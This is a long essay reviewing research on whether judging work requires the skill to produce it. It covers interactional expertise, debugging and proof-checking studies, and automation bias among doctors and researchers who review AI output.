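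Ryle is more persuasive about hidden defects. One of the uses of know-how he lists is working back from a faulty result to the error that caused it, which the householder can't do. She can see a crack in her wall, but a surveyor may see that the foundations are too shallow. The surveyor knows a lot about building, but he may never have laid a brick, and may have learned what he knows from other people's walls and from years of talking to builders. If that is possible, Ryle is right that a critic needs some of the builder's knowledge but wrong that she needs to be able to build.

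### Learning a field by talking to the people in it

Harry Collins, a sociologist, has spent much of his career among physicists who try to detect gravitational waves, which are ripples in space from events such as black hole collisions. By the late 1990s he was joining in their technical arguments, although he could neither do their calculations nor run their experiments. Collins (2004) gave the first full account of the expertise he had acquired in *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge*.

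He and Robert Evans distinguish two kinds of expertise. *Contributory expertise* is the ability to do a field's practical work well enough to contribute to it. *Interactional expertise* is command of the field's language and reasoning without the ability to practise it. (Physicists can talk physics too, so Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, now say that they have both kinds, and call people like Collins "special" interactional experts.)

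People acquire interactional expertise through long conversation with those who do the work. Reading is not enough, as Collins and Evans illustrate with a 1996 paper by the physicist Joseph Weber, which linked gamma-ray bursts to his earlier claims to have detected gravitational waves. An outsider who came across it in a library would have taken it for ordinary science, but other specialists paid it no attention, and anyone who spent time with them would have known that. Such knowledge is useful to a judge, but it is different from being able to read Weber's paper and find what is wrong with it.

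Collins and Evans go further with their "strong interactional hypothesis", which holds that someone who has only talked to practitioners can in principle become so fluent that no test conducted purely in language could tell them apart. They also say that such a person's understanding can be as good as a practitioner's for making technical judgements. If they are right, a critic needn't be able to write, experiment or sew, provided she has spent enough time talking with people who can.

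They present the hypothesis as a bold guess meant to provoke experiments, and admit that they did not really believe it when they began testing blind people in 2007. They wanted to find where it failed, and were surprised when they could not. They say it is very hard to prove or disprove, because someone who fails a test may not have had enough conversation, and someone who passes may have learned from more than conversation.

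### The imitation games

Collins and his colleagues tested for interactional expertise by adapting the imitation game, which Alan Turing had proposed as a test for machines. A judge from one group sends written questions to two people. One is another member of the group, who answers naturally, and the other is an outsider pretending to belong. The judge tries to identify the outsider.

*Experiments with interactional expertise* (2006) reports the first games designed for this purpose, which involved colour-blindness and perfect pitch. Colour-blind people grow up surrounded by talk about colour. When they pretended to see colours normally, judges with normal vision could identify them no better than chance. Outsiders who had not been immersed in a group's language were easier to identify.

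In the best-known test, a gravitational-wave specialist set seven questions, and Collins and a gravitational-wave physicist each answered them. One question was whether a radio wave could have the same effect as a gravitational wave on a detector whose end mirrors carried equal and opposite electric charges. Nine researchers in the field then read both sets of answers and tried to identify the physicist. According to United Press International's *Faking it for physicists* (2006), seven were unsure and two chose Collins.

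In the blog post *Another hoax in physics?*, Rivelles (2006) gives different figures for the same panel, with seven choosing Collins, one choosing the physicist and one undecided. The two accounts can't both be right, but in both, at most one of the nine recognised their colleague. Rivelles also describes a second panel of eight researchers, mostly from the humanities, of whom five chose the physicist, two chose Collins and one could not decide. This is weak evidence that the outsiders were better judges, because if seven people decided by tossing a coin, five or more would be right over a fifth of the time.

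Collins and Evans acknowledge restricting the test. They banned mathematical questions and personal ones, such as who had supervised the physicist's doctorate. They also edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style and had the judges concentrate on the substance.

### What passing the test leaves out

In this experiment, Collins produced answers and other people judged them. He was not asked to find mistakes in a piece of physics, so his score is neither a hit rate nor a false-alarm rate. The judges were also asked to identify the physicist, not to decide whose answers were correct. A test of his evaluative skill would have given him and some physicists the same set of papers, some with mistakes in them, and compared their d′. Many of those mistakes would probably have been in the mathematics, which the imitation game excluded.

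All nine judges could do the work themselves, but after reading two sets of answers about it, hardly any could tell which writer could also do it. This is a problem for anyone who selects reviewers by interviewing them.

An argument Collins had in 2000 with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, is better evidence about finding errors. LIGO was building gravitational-wave detectors with arms four kilometres long. Collins, drawing on the doubts of a disaffected LIGO scientist, Bob Spero, told Barish that the project needed more basic research into noise, the disturbances that could drown out a signal. Barish made a strong case that only engineering remained, because a 40-metre prototype had already reduced noise to about the level LIGO required, and a detector a hundred times longer would be a hundred times more sensitive.

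Collins asked whether the prototype used power recycling, a technique that builds up more laser light inside the detector. It didn't, but the large detectors would need it. Collins then asked whether the new arrangement could add new noise. Barish agreed that it could, but said this would be "technical" noise, tedious to remove but no threat to the project.

Collins could not have built the detector, but he found a real gap in its director's argument. This is a single case, however, and Collins himself recorded and annotated it. The original doubts were Spero's, and Barish didn't change his mind. When Collins later tried to work out some principles of gravitational-wave data analysis for himself, he got into another argument with the physicists, and Collins and Evans describe the attempt as futile and perhaps misguided. He seems to have been better at questioning an argument put to him in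 conversation than at judging work that required his own analysis.

### Objections from mathematics, practice and definition

*Spot the physicist*, Physics World's review of Collins and Evans's book *Rethinking Expertise*, objects to the ban on mathematics. Collins and Evans had defended the ban by arguing that physicists don't do mathematics when they referee papers or discuss grants, and that many hardly need it. The reviewer asked an experimental gravitational-wave physicist, who said mathematics was central to his work.

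The reviewer also argues that a physicist from another field would referee a paper on gravitational waves better than a sociologist who could pass the imitation game, because the physicist has general skills in mathematics, instruments and data that the sociologist lacks. This supports a loose version of Ryle's claim, that a critic must have done work of broadly the same kind. Collins and colleagues now accept that experts can bring technical skill from one science to another, but only if they also learn to talk to the specialists in the new field. Neither side has compared the two kinds of referee on papers with known faults, so the reviewer's view is reasonable but untested.

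Ribeiro and Lima argue that deep understanding depends on practice, or at least on being physically present where people do the work. They give the example of trainees who found it helpful to visit their future workplace. Collins and Evans (2016), in *A thousand words is worth a picture*, reply that a visit may be efficient without being necessary, since the trainees might have learned as much from much more conversation. This is logically correct, but it makes the hypothesis that conversation can be enough very difficult to refute, because a defender can always say there wasn't enough of it. Collins and Evans accept another of Ribeiro and Lima's points, that the outcome of an imitation game depends on the judge as well as the pretender. An outsider may pass because the judge couldn't think of a revealing question.

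Goddiksen (2014), in *Clarifying interactional and contributory expertise*, considers the distinction useful but finds "substantial inconsistencies" in how Collins and Evans draw it. One concerns whether passing an imitation game is part of the definition. Collins and Evans deny that it ever was and point out that most of their results compare groups rather than certify individuals.

Collins and colleagues have trouble drawing the boundary between interactional and contributory expertise. They admit that they still can't say which kind literary critics have. Peer reviewers are also hard to place, because their expertise is mainly interactional and yet they clearly contribute to science. They regard these as borderline cases that may annoy philosophers but cause no serious practical difficulty. But the job of critics and reviewers is to judge, so the distinction is least clear in the cases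 where it would help most in deciding what a judge must be able to do.

Other scholars want to widen the concept. CoLab's *Interactional Expertise*, a page by a Canadian research group, suggests that the concept could help recognize relevant knowledge held by people whom nobody now regards as experts. Collins and Evans resist this because people easily believe they understand a science when they don't. Their example is the parents who campaigned against the MMR vaccine. These parents cared deeply and had read a great deal, but they could not tell which papers specialists took seriously. Collins and Evans also warn that a clear explanation can make readers feel they understand a subject when they could not continue the argument themselves.

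### Judging the expert instead of the work

Most people who depend on experts will never spend ten years in conversation with them. As a reviewer in American Scientist (2008) complained, Collins and Evans don't explain how a juror or a patient should decide which experts to trust. The philosopher Alvin Goldman had taken up that problem in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). Suppose that the householder asks two surveyors about the crack in her wall. One says that the foundations are failing and the other says that the clay under the house shrinks every summer. She can't assess the evidence, but Goldman describes five things that she can look at:

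- **The argument between them.** She may notice that one surveyor answers every objection while the other avoids them, even if she can't tell whether the answers are true.
- **What other surveyors think.** Their agreement counts only if they reached it at least partly independently. Ten who merely repeat the first one's report add nothing.
- **What qualified people think of the two surveyors,** including the bodies that award their credentials.
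- **Their interests.** One of them may own a company that repairs foundations.
- **Their track records.** She can ask what each has predicted in the past and whether it came true.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best of these, because a claim that only an expert can assess today may later become one that anybody can check. A layperson can't verify an astronomer's calculation of the next eclipse, but she can see whether it happens when predicted.

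People do judge experts in these ways. Collins and colleagues describe residents near the Sellafield nuclear plant in England who distrusted official reassurances because the plant had not been fully open with them before. Specialists rely on similar clues. When gravitational-wave physicists assessed one another's experiments, they considered factors such as a colleague's honesty, past failures, university and even nationality. They could do the work themselves, but evidently they still had to decide whom to believe.

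All five methods assess the surveyors, not the wall. The householder may be able to use them to judge which of the two is more likely to be right, but not whether a surveyor who is right nine times out of ten is wrong about this crack. She also has the advantage of two opinions. If she had asked only one surveyor and been told not to worry, she might never have known there was anything to dispute.

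C. Thi Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* (2020), considers fields in which Goldman's best method is unavailable. If a building's foundations really are failing, an outsider will eventually be able to tell from the wall. Nguyen calls a field a "cognitive island" if it has no such test that an outsider could apply, and no link to another field that has one. In such a field, it takes expertise to recognise an expert. Moral and artistic judgement are likely examples.

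Some philosophers have concluded that outsiders can't use expert advice on such an island at all. Nguyen thinks this is too pessimistic, since people have some ways to find good advisers, but he warns of a trap he calls a runaway echo chamber. Someone with poor judgement chooses advisers who share her mistakes. They confirm those mistakes and make her judgement worse, so she chooses even worse advisers next time, and to her this feels like learning.

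If Nguyen is right, a person with no evaluative skill can't safely rely on others for all of it, at least in these fields. This is weaker than Ryle's claim, because the expertise she needs is mostly an ability to judge. Someone may need a good ear for jazz to know which jazz critics are worth reading, but Nguyen's argument doesn't imply that she must be able to play.

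## Do people who are good at a task find more errors in it?

Ryle thought that a critic needs some ability to do the work but never specified how much. One way to find out is to measure how well the same people do a task and how well they judge work on it. Researchers have done this most often with programmers, who have to write programs and debug them (find and fix their faults). Michaeli and Romeike report in *Current Status and Perspectives of Debugging in the K12 Classroom* that professional developers spend 20 to 40% of their working time debugging.

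If people need to be good at producing something to judge it well, hardly any good debuggers should be bad programmers. If that skill is also enough to judge well, there should be hardly any good programmers who struggle to debug.

### Good programmers who debug badly

Fitzgerald, Lewandowski and colleagues (2008), in *Debugging*, gave 21 students from seven colleges and universities a programming task and a debugging task. The students were taking their second programming course, and the bugs were typical of a first course. Most of the good debuggers were also good programmers, but some good programmers were poor at debugging.

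The students found 70% of the bugs and fixed 97% of those they found. They had more trouble finding bugs than fixing them, although the bugs they found may also have been the easier ones to fix. They had the most trouble with arithmetic errors and wrong loop conditions, such as a loop that stops one item too early, which looks much like a correct one.

*Debugging: The Good, the Bad, and the Quirky* (2008) describes students who spotted errors because the code "just didn't look right", and others who introduced new bugs while trying to remove old ones. Intuition about how code looks can also cause false alarms. In *A Think-aloud Study of Novice Debugging*, Whalley, Settle and Luxton-Reilly mention earlier research in which beginners deleted correct code because they found it suspicious.

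Ahmadzadeh and colleagues (2005) found the same asymmetry among beginners in computer science. According to Whalley and colleagues, the good programmers who debugged badly did not understand how the program was structured. The students said they struggled because someone else had written it. Engineers who review an AI's code are also always reading code they didn't write.

### Why the asymmetry proves less than it seems to

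If their tests were accurate, these two studies show that programming skill isn't sufficient for debugging, because some good programmers debugged badly. People often take the studies to show that programming skill is also necessary, but this is harder to establish, because the same asymmetry between the two skills would appear if the debugging test were simply harder to do well on.

Suppose 100 students take a writing test and a debugging test, and 24 of them do well on both. The table shows what happens if one test is harder than the other.

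| Harder test | Good programmers | Good debuggers | Good at both | Good debuggers who program well | Good programmers who debug well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debugging | 60 | 30 | 24 | 80% | 40% |
| Writing | 30 | 60 | 24 | 40% | 80% |

Programming looks like a requirement for debugging when the debugging test is hard, and a hard programming test makes the reverse appear true. The two skills overlap to the same extent in both cases, and neither requires the other.

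A sample of 21 is also too small to rule out exceptions. Even if a quarter of all good debuggers were poor programmers, a random sample of ten good debuggers would include no poor programmers about one time in eighteen. Fitzgerald and colleagues report only that *most* good debuggers were good programmers. The exceptions might refute the claim that debugging requires programming skill, or they might be good programmers who did worse than usual on the programming task.

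A larger sample of the same kind wouldn't settle the question either, because everyone in these studies was learning to program by writing programs. None of them had learned only to read and check programs, so the studies can't show whether someone could check a program well without being able to write one.

Two larger studies found a modest relationship. In *Beyond the Traceback* (2026), people who answered more multiple-choice questions about Python correctly were more likely to fix a faulty piece of code (r = 0.37). *RTMS* (2026) reports a weaker correlation between programming expertise and debugging performance among 120 people (r = 0.23). Squaring these correlations shows that the two measures share about 14% of their variation in the first study and 5% in the second.

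The second study also tested a system that gave people feedback as they debugged. The correlation was significant only in the group without feedback, which may mean that the feedback helped less expert people catch up. But each of the four groups had only about thirty people, so a correlation would have to reach roughly 0.36 to be significant. A modest advantage for experts could easily go undetected.

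### Writing and debugging as separate abilities

Feddon and Charness (1999) compared the two skills more directly in *Component Relationships Depend on Skill in Programming?*. They gave 35 students who knew the programming language C eight short problems each. Two problems asked the students to write a program, two to modify one, two to explain what one did, and two to find and fix bugs. The last two problems contained seven bugs in total.

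Students who wrote programs well also tended to modify them well (r = 0.61) and, to a lesser extent, to explain them well (r = 0.35). The correlation between writing and debugging was not significant. A factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying abilities that could account for the pattern of scores, grouped writing with modifying, and explaining with debugging. Feddon and Charness suggest that the first group may reflect generating programs and the second evaluating them.

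The study is too small to be good evidence that the ability to evaluate work is independent of the ability to produce it. With 35 students, a true correlation of 0.3 between writing and debugging would fail to reach significance more often than not. The study's method of factor analysis also forces the factors to be uncorrelated, so it couldn't have shown that the two abilities were related. In addition, the two markers agreed poorly on the explanations.

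The more experienced students debugged better, with three graduate students averaging 9.05 out of 10 and the beginners averaging 6.3. Among the beginners alone, debugging formed its own group, separate from both explaining and writing. Feddon and Charness tentatively conclude that the relationship between the skills changes with experience, but three advanced students were too few to show whether writing and debugging are more closely related in experts.

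### Vessey's professional programmers

Vessey (1984) studied whether professional programmers find bugs faster as they gain experience. Sixteen programmers at a government computer centre in Brisbane talked aloud while debugging a program that printed a sales report. The program used a switch to record that it had reached a new branch of the company. One version was missing the line that turned the switch off, so it treated every sale as the first in a new branch. The other version was missing a similar line in a deeper part of the program.

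Vessey sorted the programmers into eight experts and eight novices in two ways. First she asked their managers, who judged mostly by how long someone had held a programming job. Then she used how smoothly the programmers had debugged. Those who seldom went back over the problem or jumped around the program counted as experts, on the theory that they were taking in the program as large, meaningful chunks.

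| How Vessey chose the experts | Experts' average time | Novices' average time |
|---|---|---|
| Managers' assessment | 20 min 24 s | 23 min 19 s |
| How smoothly they debugged | 15 min 40 s | 28 min 3 s |

The gap in speed is large only when "expert" means someone who debugged smoothly. That definition is nearly circular, because people who keep having to recheck things usually take longer. The people whom managers classed as experts had more experience, but they were only three minutes faster on average. The fastest of all 16 participants had been a working programmer for two weeks.

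Vessey's results suggest that years in the job are a poor guide to who should review code. They don't show that the ability to write programs is unimportant for debugging, because she didn't measure how well anyone could write them. The programmer who debugged fastest may have been very good at writing programs.

One programmer found the bug in under 14 minutes and then took another 25 to convince himself that he was right. Vessey concluded that the programmer didn't know how the program worked. An engineer in his position might correctly reject an AI's change but be unable to defend the decision to a colleague who wanted to use the change.

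### What debugging tests leave out

All of Vessey's programmers knew that the program contained an error. They had copies of the correct report and the faulty one, so they could see what had gone wrong and only had to find the cause. An overseer usually has to decide whether anything is wrong, often without a correct version for comparison.

A debugging score mostly measures how often people find real bugs, not how often they flag correct code as wrong. People usually have to fix the bug too, so the tests also measure a little skill at writing code. That may make writing code and judging it look more closely related than they are.

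### Checking mathematical proofs

Research on mathematical proofs comes closer to an overseer's task, because readers have to decide whether an argument proves its conclusion. In *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts* (2003), Annie and John Selden gave eight mathematics undergraduates four arguments written by other students. Each argument was supposed to prove that if the square of a whole number is a multiple of 3, the number is too.

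One of the arguments proved the converse, that if a number is a multiple of 3, so is its square. Any multiple of 3 can be written as 3k, and its square is 9k², or 3 × 3k², which is a multiple of 3. Every line is correct, so a reader who only checks the algebra will find no error, but the argument starts from what it was supposed to prove.

The undergraduates' first judgements were right a little less than half the time, no better than guessing. By the end of the interviews, after rereading and discussing the arguments, they were right about four times in five. They hadn't taken a course in the meantime, so they apparently already knew much of what they needed but hadn't used it on a first reading. With only eight students and four arguments, the size of the improvement is uncertain.

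Matthew Inglis and Lara Alcock (2012), in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, recorded the eye movements of 18 first-year undergraduates and 12 research mathematicians as they judged short arguments. The undergraduates spent a larger share of their time on surface features such as the formulas. The mathematicians moved back and forth more between consecutive lines, which suggests that they were working out why each line was supposed to follow from the last. Proofs often leave out this reasoning, which may contain a mistake.

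The mathematicians also disagreed about whether some of the arguments were valid, although the arguments were short and elementary. So even professional mathematicians don't all apply the same standard to a proof. They also differ from first-year students in more than their ability to write proofs. They have spent years marking students' work and refereeing papers, which may be how they learned to check the unstated steps in a proof.

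### Basketball players and gymnastics judges

Sport makes it easier to find people who have watched a skill for years without being able to perform it at a high level. *Action anticipation and motor resonance in elite basketball players* (Salvatore Aglioti and colleagues, 2008) compared elite players with coaches and sports journalists, and with people who had little experience of basketball. Everyone watched videos of free throws that stopped at different moments and predicted whether the ball would go in.

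The players predicted the outcome more accurately than the coaches and journalists. Their advantage was clearest when the video stopped before the ball had left the shooter's hand. They seem to have used the movements of the shooter's body, while the others had to wait to see the ball's flight.

The researchers also stimulated the part of the brain that controls the hand and measured the response in the muscles. Watching a shot made this system more excitable in the players, coaches and journalists. Around the time the ball left the hand, it responded differently to shots that would miss, but only in the players. This fits the idea that people interpret someone else's movement using their own ability to perform it.

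Predicting a shot is somewhat different from judging it, though. A coach's job is to say what is wrong with a player's technique and how to correct it, and a coach may be much better at that than at guessing the result from half a second of video. Elite players may also have had unusually quick eyes before they became elite.

In *Gymnastic judges benefit from their own motor experience as gymnasts* (2012), Alexandra Pizzera had 58 gymnastics judges score videos of 31 gymnasts performing a skill on the balance beam. Judges who could perform the skill themselves scored it more accurately than those who could not.

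This is perhaps the best evidence here for the value of doing the work, because all 58 were already judges who had learned the rules and practised applying them. But Pizzera did not decide at random who would learn the skill, so those who had learned it may also have started gymnastics younger, trained longer or watched it more. Even if performing the skill does improve judgement, her study doesn't show that it is necessary. Gymnastics evidently qualifies judges who can't do everything they score, and she found only that they are less accurate.

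### Laypeople who rate surgeons

Some people who cannot perform surgery have matched experts' judgements of it. In *Crowd-Sourced Assessment of Technical Skills* (2014), Carolyn Chen, Lee White and colleagues showed a short video of robotic surgery to several hundred paid online workers and a small group of experienced surgeons. Both groups scored it on a standard scale that covers skills such as moving efficiently and coordinating both hands. The crowd's average score was almost the same as the surgeons'.

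Testing whether a crowd can tell good surgeons from bad ones requires more than one video, so Khurshid Ghani and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring to Improve*, compared ratings of videos from twelve surgeons who removed prostates with a surgical robot. The crowd's ratings broadly agreed with those of other surgeons.

This doesn't show that any one of these workers could supervise an operation, because averages hide individual errors. If each person's score is typically off by three points in a random direction, the average of 400 people will typically be off by only 0.15. The online shop from the earlier example would have to show each database change to hundreds of people to get the same benefit. Even then, averaging can't remove a mistake that everybody makes. If nobody knows which artery the surgeon should leave alone, a smooth cut through it will score well however many people are asked.

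The scale also helped the raters, because surgeons had already decided which features of an operation matter and described them in terms that a layperson can see. The raters needed to recognise a jerky movement, which is a very different skill from operating, and they were not asked whether the operation was the right one to do. These studies refute the idea that every useful judgement of skilled work requires the skill to do it, but they don't show that a layperson could have worked out what to look for.

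### Outsiders who inspect requirements

In *The Impact of Educational Background on the Effectiveness of Requirements Inspections* (2008), Jeffrey Carver, Nachiappan Nagappan and Alan Page had more than 70 professionals at Microsoft look for defects in a document describing what a piece of planned software must do. Those with degrees in subjects unrelated to computer science found significantly more defects than those with computer science degrees.

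One possible reason is that computer scientists know how to build the system, so they fill gaps in the document without noticing them. If a requirement says that the system must "sort customers by name", a programmer may assume that this means family name, while a reader from another field might ask which name is meant.

The result is weaker evidence against Ryle's view than it first appears. The inspectors were checking a document written mostly in ordinary language, so the relevant skill is writing requirements, and a computer science degree is a poor measure of that. The people with other degrees were also professionals, and many may have known a good deal about software. The study does show that an organisation can choose the wrong kind of expert as a reviewer, since the person best qualified to write the code may not be the one best qualified to check the requirements for it.

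### Kruger and Dunning

The psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning gave the best-known argument that doing and judging rely on the same skills. In *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999), they proposed that people who perform badly at something often can't tell, because they lack the skills they would need to notice. Someone who doesn't know the rules of grammar, for example, will make grammatical mistakes and fail to recognise them.

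"Unskilled and Unaware of It" (Kruger and Dunning, 1999) tested students on humour, logic and grammar. Students in the bottom quarter did better than about 12% of the group on average, but they estimated that they had done better than about 62%.

Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller objected in *Unskilled, unaware, or both?* (2002) that this pattern could appear even if the worst performers had no special difficulty judging themselves. Test scores depend partly on luck, so the lowest scorers include some people who were unlucky, and their estimates of themselves will be higher than their scores. If nearly everyone also thinks they are somewhat above average, the lowest scorers will look very overconfident, while the highest scorers will look fairly accurate or even modest.

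Kruger and Dunning replied that the pattern remained after they corrected for the unreliability of their tests. Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski (2020) later tested the intelligence of more than 900 people and concluded that the effect was mostly a statistical artefact. Rachel Jansen, Anna Rafferty and Thomas Griffiths (2021) compared mathematical models of how several thousand people estimated their own scores in grammar and logic. They found that luck and general optimism explained much of the pattern, but that a model in which poor performers were also worse at telling whether each of their answers was right fitted the data better. The effect may therefore be real, but smaller than the famous percentiles suggest.

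Most of this debate is about how people judge themselves, while an overseer has to judge someone else's work. In a part of the original research that is closer to the overseer's task, Kruger and Dunning invited back the best and worst performers on the grammar test and had them mark other students' answers. The worst performers marked less accurately. The objection about luck is weak here because the markers weren't estimating their own scores. If some of the worst performers had merely been unlucky on the test, that would have reduced the difference in accuracy between the two groups.

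But the grammar test measured how well people judge sentences, not how well they write them. Participants saw sentences with a part underlined and decided whether that part was correct or which of several alternatives should replace it. The result shows, unsurprisingly, that people who judge sentences badly also judge other people's judgements of sentences badly. It doesn't show whether a person who writes poor sentences might be a good editor.

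### Three explanations for the correlations

In most of these studies, people who did a task better were somewhat better at judging it. That could be because both activities depend on the same knowledge, because doing the work teaches people to judge it, or because people who do the work get more practice judging it.

*Shared knowledge* is probably part of the explanation in programming. Michaeli and Romeike cite a classification of what a person needs to know to debug a program, which includes what the program is meant to do, what it actually does, the programming language, programming in general, common bugs and debugging techniques. Whalley and colleagues also conclude that understanding a program is necessary for debugging it, though not sufficient. Writing programs requires most of the same knowledge, but a person could learn much of it by reading. If shared knowledge explained the whole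 correlation, someone who had it but had never written a program would debug as well as a programmer.

People may even learn to read code before they can learn to write it well. In *A Cognitive-Load-Informed Decomposition of Debugging Subskills With Targeted Exercises*, Pozzan, Bollin and Vardanega (2026) draw on a theory that beginners first learn to trace code, working through it line by line to see what it does, then learn to see how its parts fit together, and only then benefit much from writing a lot of code themselves. If this theory is right, people need some skill at evaluating code before they can become good at writing it, and good debuggers would tend to be good programmers because both skills depend on reading code. Pozzan and colleagues offer their own model as a conjecture and did not test it.

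*Practice in doing* could add something that reading can't. People who have performed a movement know how it feels, which may be why the basketball players could predict a shot from the shooter's body. Pizzera's results also suggest that practice helps, since her judges all had judging experience but differed in whether they could perform the skill. The equivalent in programming is less clear. An engineer who once deleted a table of orders by accident may check the deletion rules for the rest of her career, but a colleague who only heard the story might check them too.

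*Practice in judging* is easy to overlook because people often get it while doing the task. Anyone who has written programs for ten years has also debugged them, and mathematicians read many more proofs than they write. Researchers who compare these experts with beginners will therefore attribute to experience of doing the task whatever the experts learned from judging. This explanation would also account for the good programmers who debug badly, if they had written a lot of code but seldom had to look for faults in other people's.

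Comparing experts with beginners can't separate these explanations, since experts usually have more of all three. A researcher could instead teach everyone the same basic knowledge, then randomly assign people to practise either writing programs or reviewing them. If both groups then judged new programs equally well, the reviewers would have learned to judge without the writing practice. If the writers judged better, that would be evidence that writing programs teaches something about judging them that reviewing doesn't.

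## Do experts catch the errors that AI systems make?

The studies of debugging and proof-reading tested people on mistakes that other people had made or planted. A teacher who marks algebra homework has seen hundreds of pupils forget to change a sign, so she knows where to look. She may be worse at finding an AI's mistakes, even in the same algebra.

### Why an AI's errors may be harder to spot

Bad human work often looks bad. A student who doesn't understand a proof tends to write it clumsily, so the marker knows where to read more carefully. Language models, however, write fluently whether or not they are right. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite studies in which people took ChatGPT's fluent style, or the presence of citations, as a sign that an answer was accurate.

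AI systems also combine strengths and weaknesses that rarely occur together in one person. If a colleague had written thirty tidy lines to remove the online shop's duplicate customers, the engineer could reasonably assume that the colleague had worked with databases for years and knew about deletion rules, but she couldn't assume the same of an AI that wrote those lines.

AI may also change the order in which experts work. A radiologist may now see a suggested diagnosis before she looks at the scan, and it may influence what she looks for.

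### Automation bias and how to test for it

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to miss what it fails to flag, despite other available evidence. Researchers first described it in aviation, but it is also common in medicine. *Black Box Warning* (2023), an article on language models and infectious diseases, mentions a study of cases in which computers wrongly diagnosed an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases, and in 10% this led to unnecessary drugs.

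The bias may not be specific to advice from machines. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI or a human expert. The advice harmed their accuracy about equally in both cases.

Researchers test for automation bias by mixing wrong advice in with correct advice and comparing how often people are right with each. Ideally, the same people also judge the same cases with no advice, because otherwise a wrong answer might only mean the case was hard. Comparing beginners with experts then shows whether skill protects against the bias.

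Most of these experiments are about diagnosis, where generative skill is the ability to reach a correct diagnosis unaided. A doctor with that skill can check an AI's diagnosis by making her own and comparing the two, so if generative skill helps overseers anywhere, it should help here.

### Radiologists given wrong advice

The most commonly cited experiment is *Automation bias in mammography*, published by Dratsch and colleagues in 2023 and summarised by Sánchez. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the researchers had chosen but the radiologists believed was from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

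| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the advice was correct | Correct ratings when the advice was wrong | Fall, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 |

The most experienced group did less than three points better than the least experienced when the advice was correct, but 26 points better when it was wrong. A hospital with a good AI system could easily conclude that experience no longer matters much, because it would rarely see the cases where experience makes much difference.

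But even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of the ratings wrong when the advice was wrong. The experiment probably exaggerates what would happen in a clinic, because its advice was wrong 12 times in 40, much more often than that of AI systems in use, and no patient depended on the answers. The figures also compare ratings made with correct advice to ratings made with wrong advice, so they don't show how well each group would have done without advice.

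### Doctors given faulty advice from a language model

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI, which included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

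Other doctors scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. The doctors given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given faulty ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). These scores cover all six cases, but only three had faulty advice. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on the cases that contained them. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in each group chose to consult ChatGPT, so the average for the group with faulty advice includes doctors who never saw the errors.

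Every participant had taken the course, so the results don't show whether it helped. The published results also give only one average for each group, so they don't show whether more experienced doctors resisted the errors better.

Orson Xu and colleagues (2026) compared people with different levels of experience. According to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from Xu's department, Columbia University's DBMI, nearly 800 people, from laypeople to primary care physicians, diagnosed skin conditions with an AI tool that explained its reasoning in plain language.

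The AI's explanations improved laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when the AI was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing explanation. Medical students followed wrong advice more readily than experienced doctors did.

If both of the laypeople's figures are measured from the same starting point, the explanations would help laypeople on average whenever the AI was right more than about 62% of the time. That may be a good reason for laypeople to use the tool, but not for them to oversee it, because their accuracy rises and falls with the AI's and they therefore add little protection against its mistakes.

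Doctors can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice. Sánchez describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors scored 76% on difficult written cases with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors must have ignored much good advice or failed to obtain it. Sánchez suggests that checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one, whereas a doctor can check a suspicious spot on a scan by looking at it. That would explain why AI has helped more with scans than with written cases, but nobody has tested this directly.

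Doctors may rely on AI less outside these experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real patients, in which a classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. The doctors evidently weren't copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale. But the researchers didn't plant any wrong advice, so the trial doesn't show how the doctors would have responded to it.

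### Researchers who had already worked on the question

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had unusually well-qualified people judge an AI's work. They took research questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an AI agent had six days to write a paper good enough for the conference, with $3,000 to spend on running the model (Claude Opus 4.8) and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's papers.

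The agents did all the engineering, running hundreds of experiments and repairing faulty computing environments. Humans helped little beyond fixing a bug in the software that ran the agents. But the authors rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

A careful outsider could have found some of the faults. Both papers were over the page limit, and one had no graphs of its results. The other was about how to detect when models that make predictions from tables of data become less accurate on new data. The agent tested a few signals from inside such a model, found that none helped, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy, and a reader can see why without knowing anything about these models.

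Other criticisms depended on knowing the field:

- Nguyen recognised the method that the agent recommended as either identical to one earlier method or a fraction of another.
- He knew that the code for a rival method was public, so the agent had no need to compare its own method with a home-made imitation.
- He also knew from his own work that the signals the agent had tried don't help. He could therefore accept the failed experiments while rejecting the conclusion that the agent drew from them.
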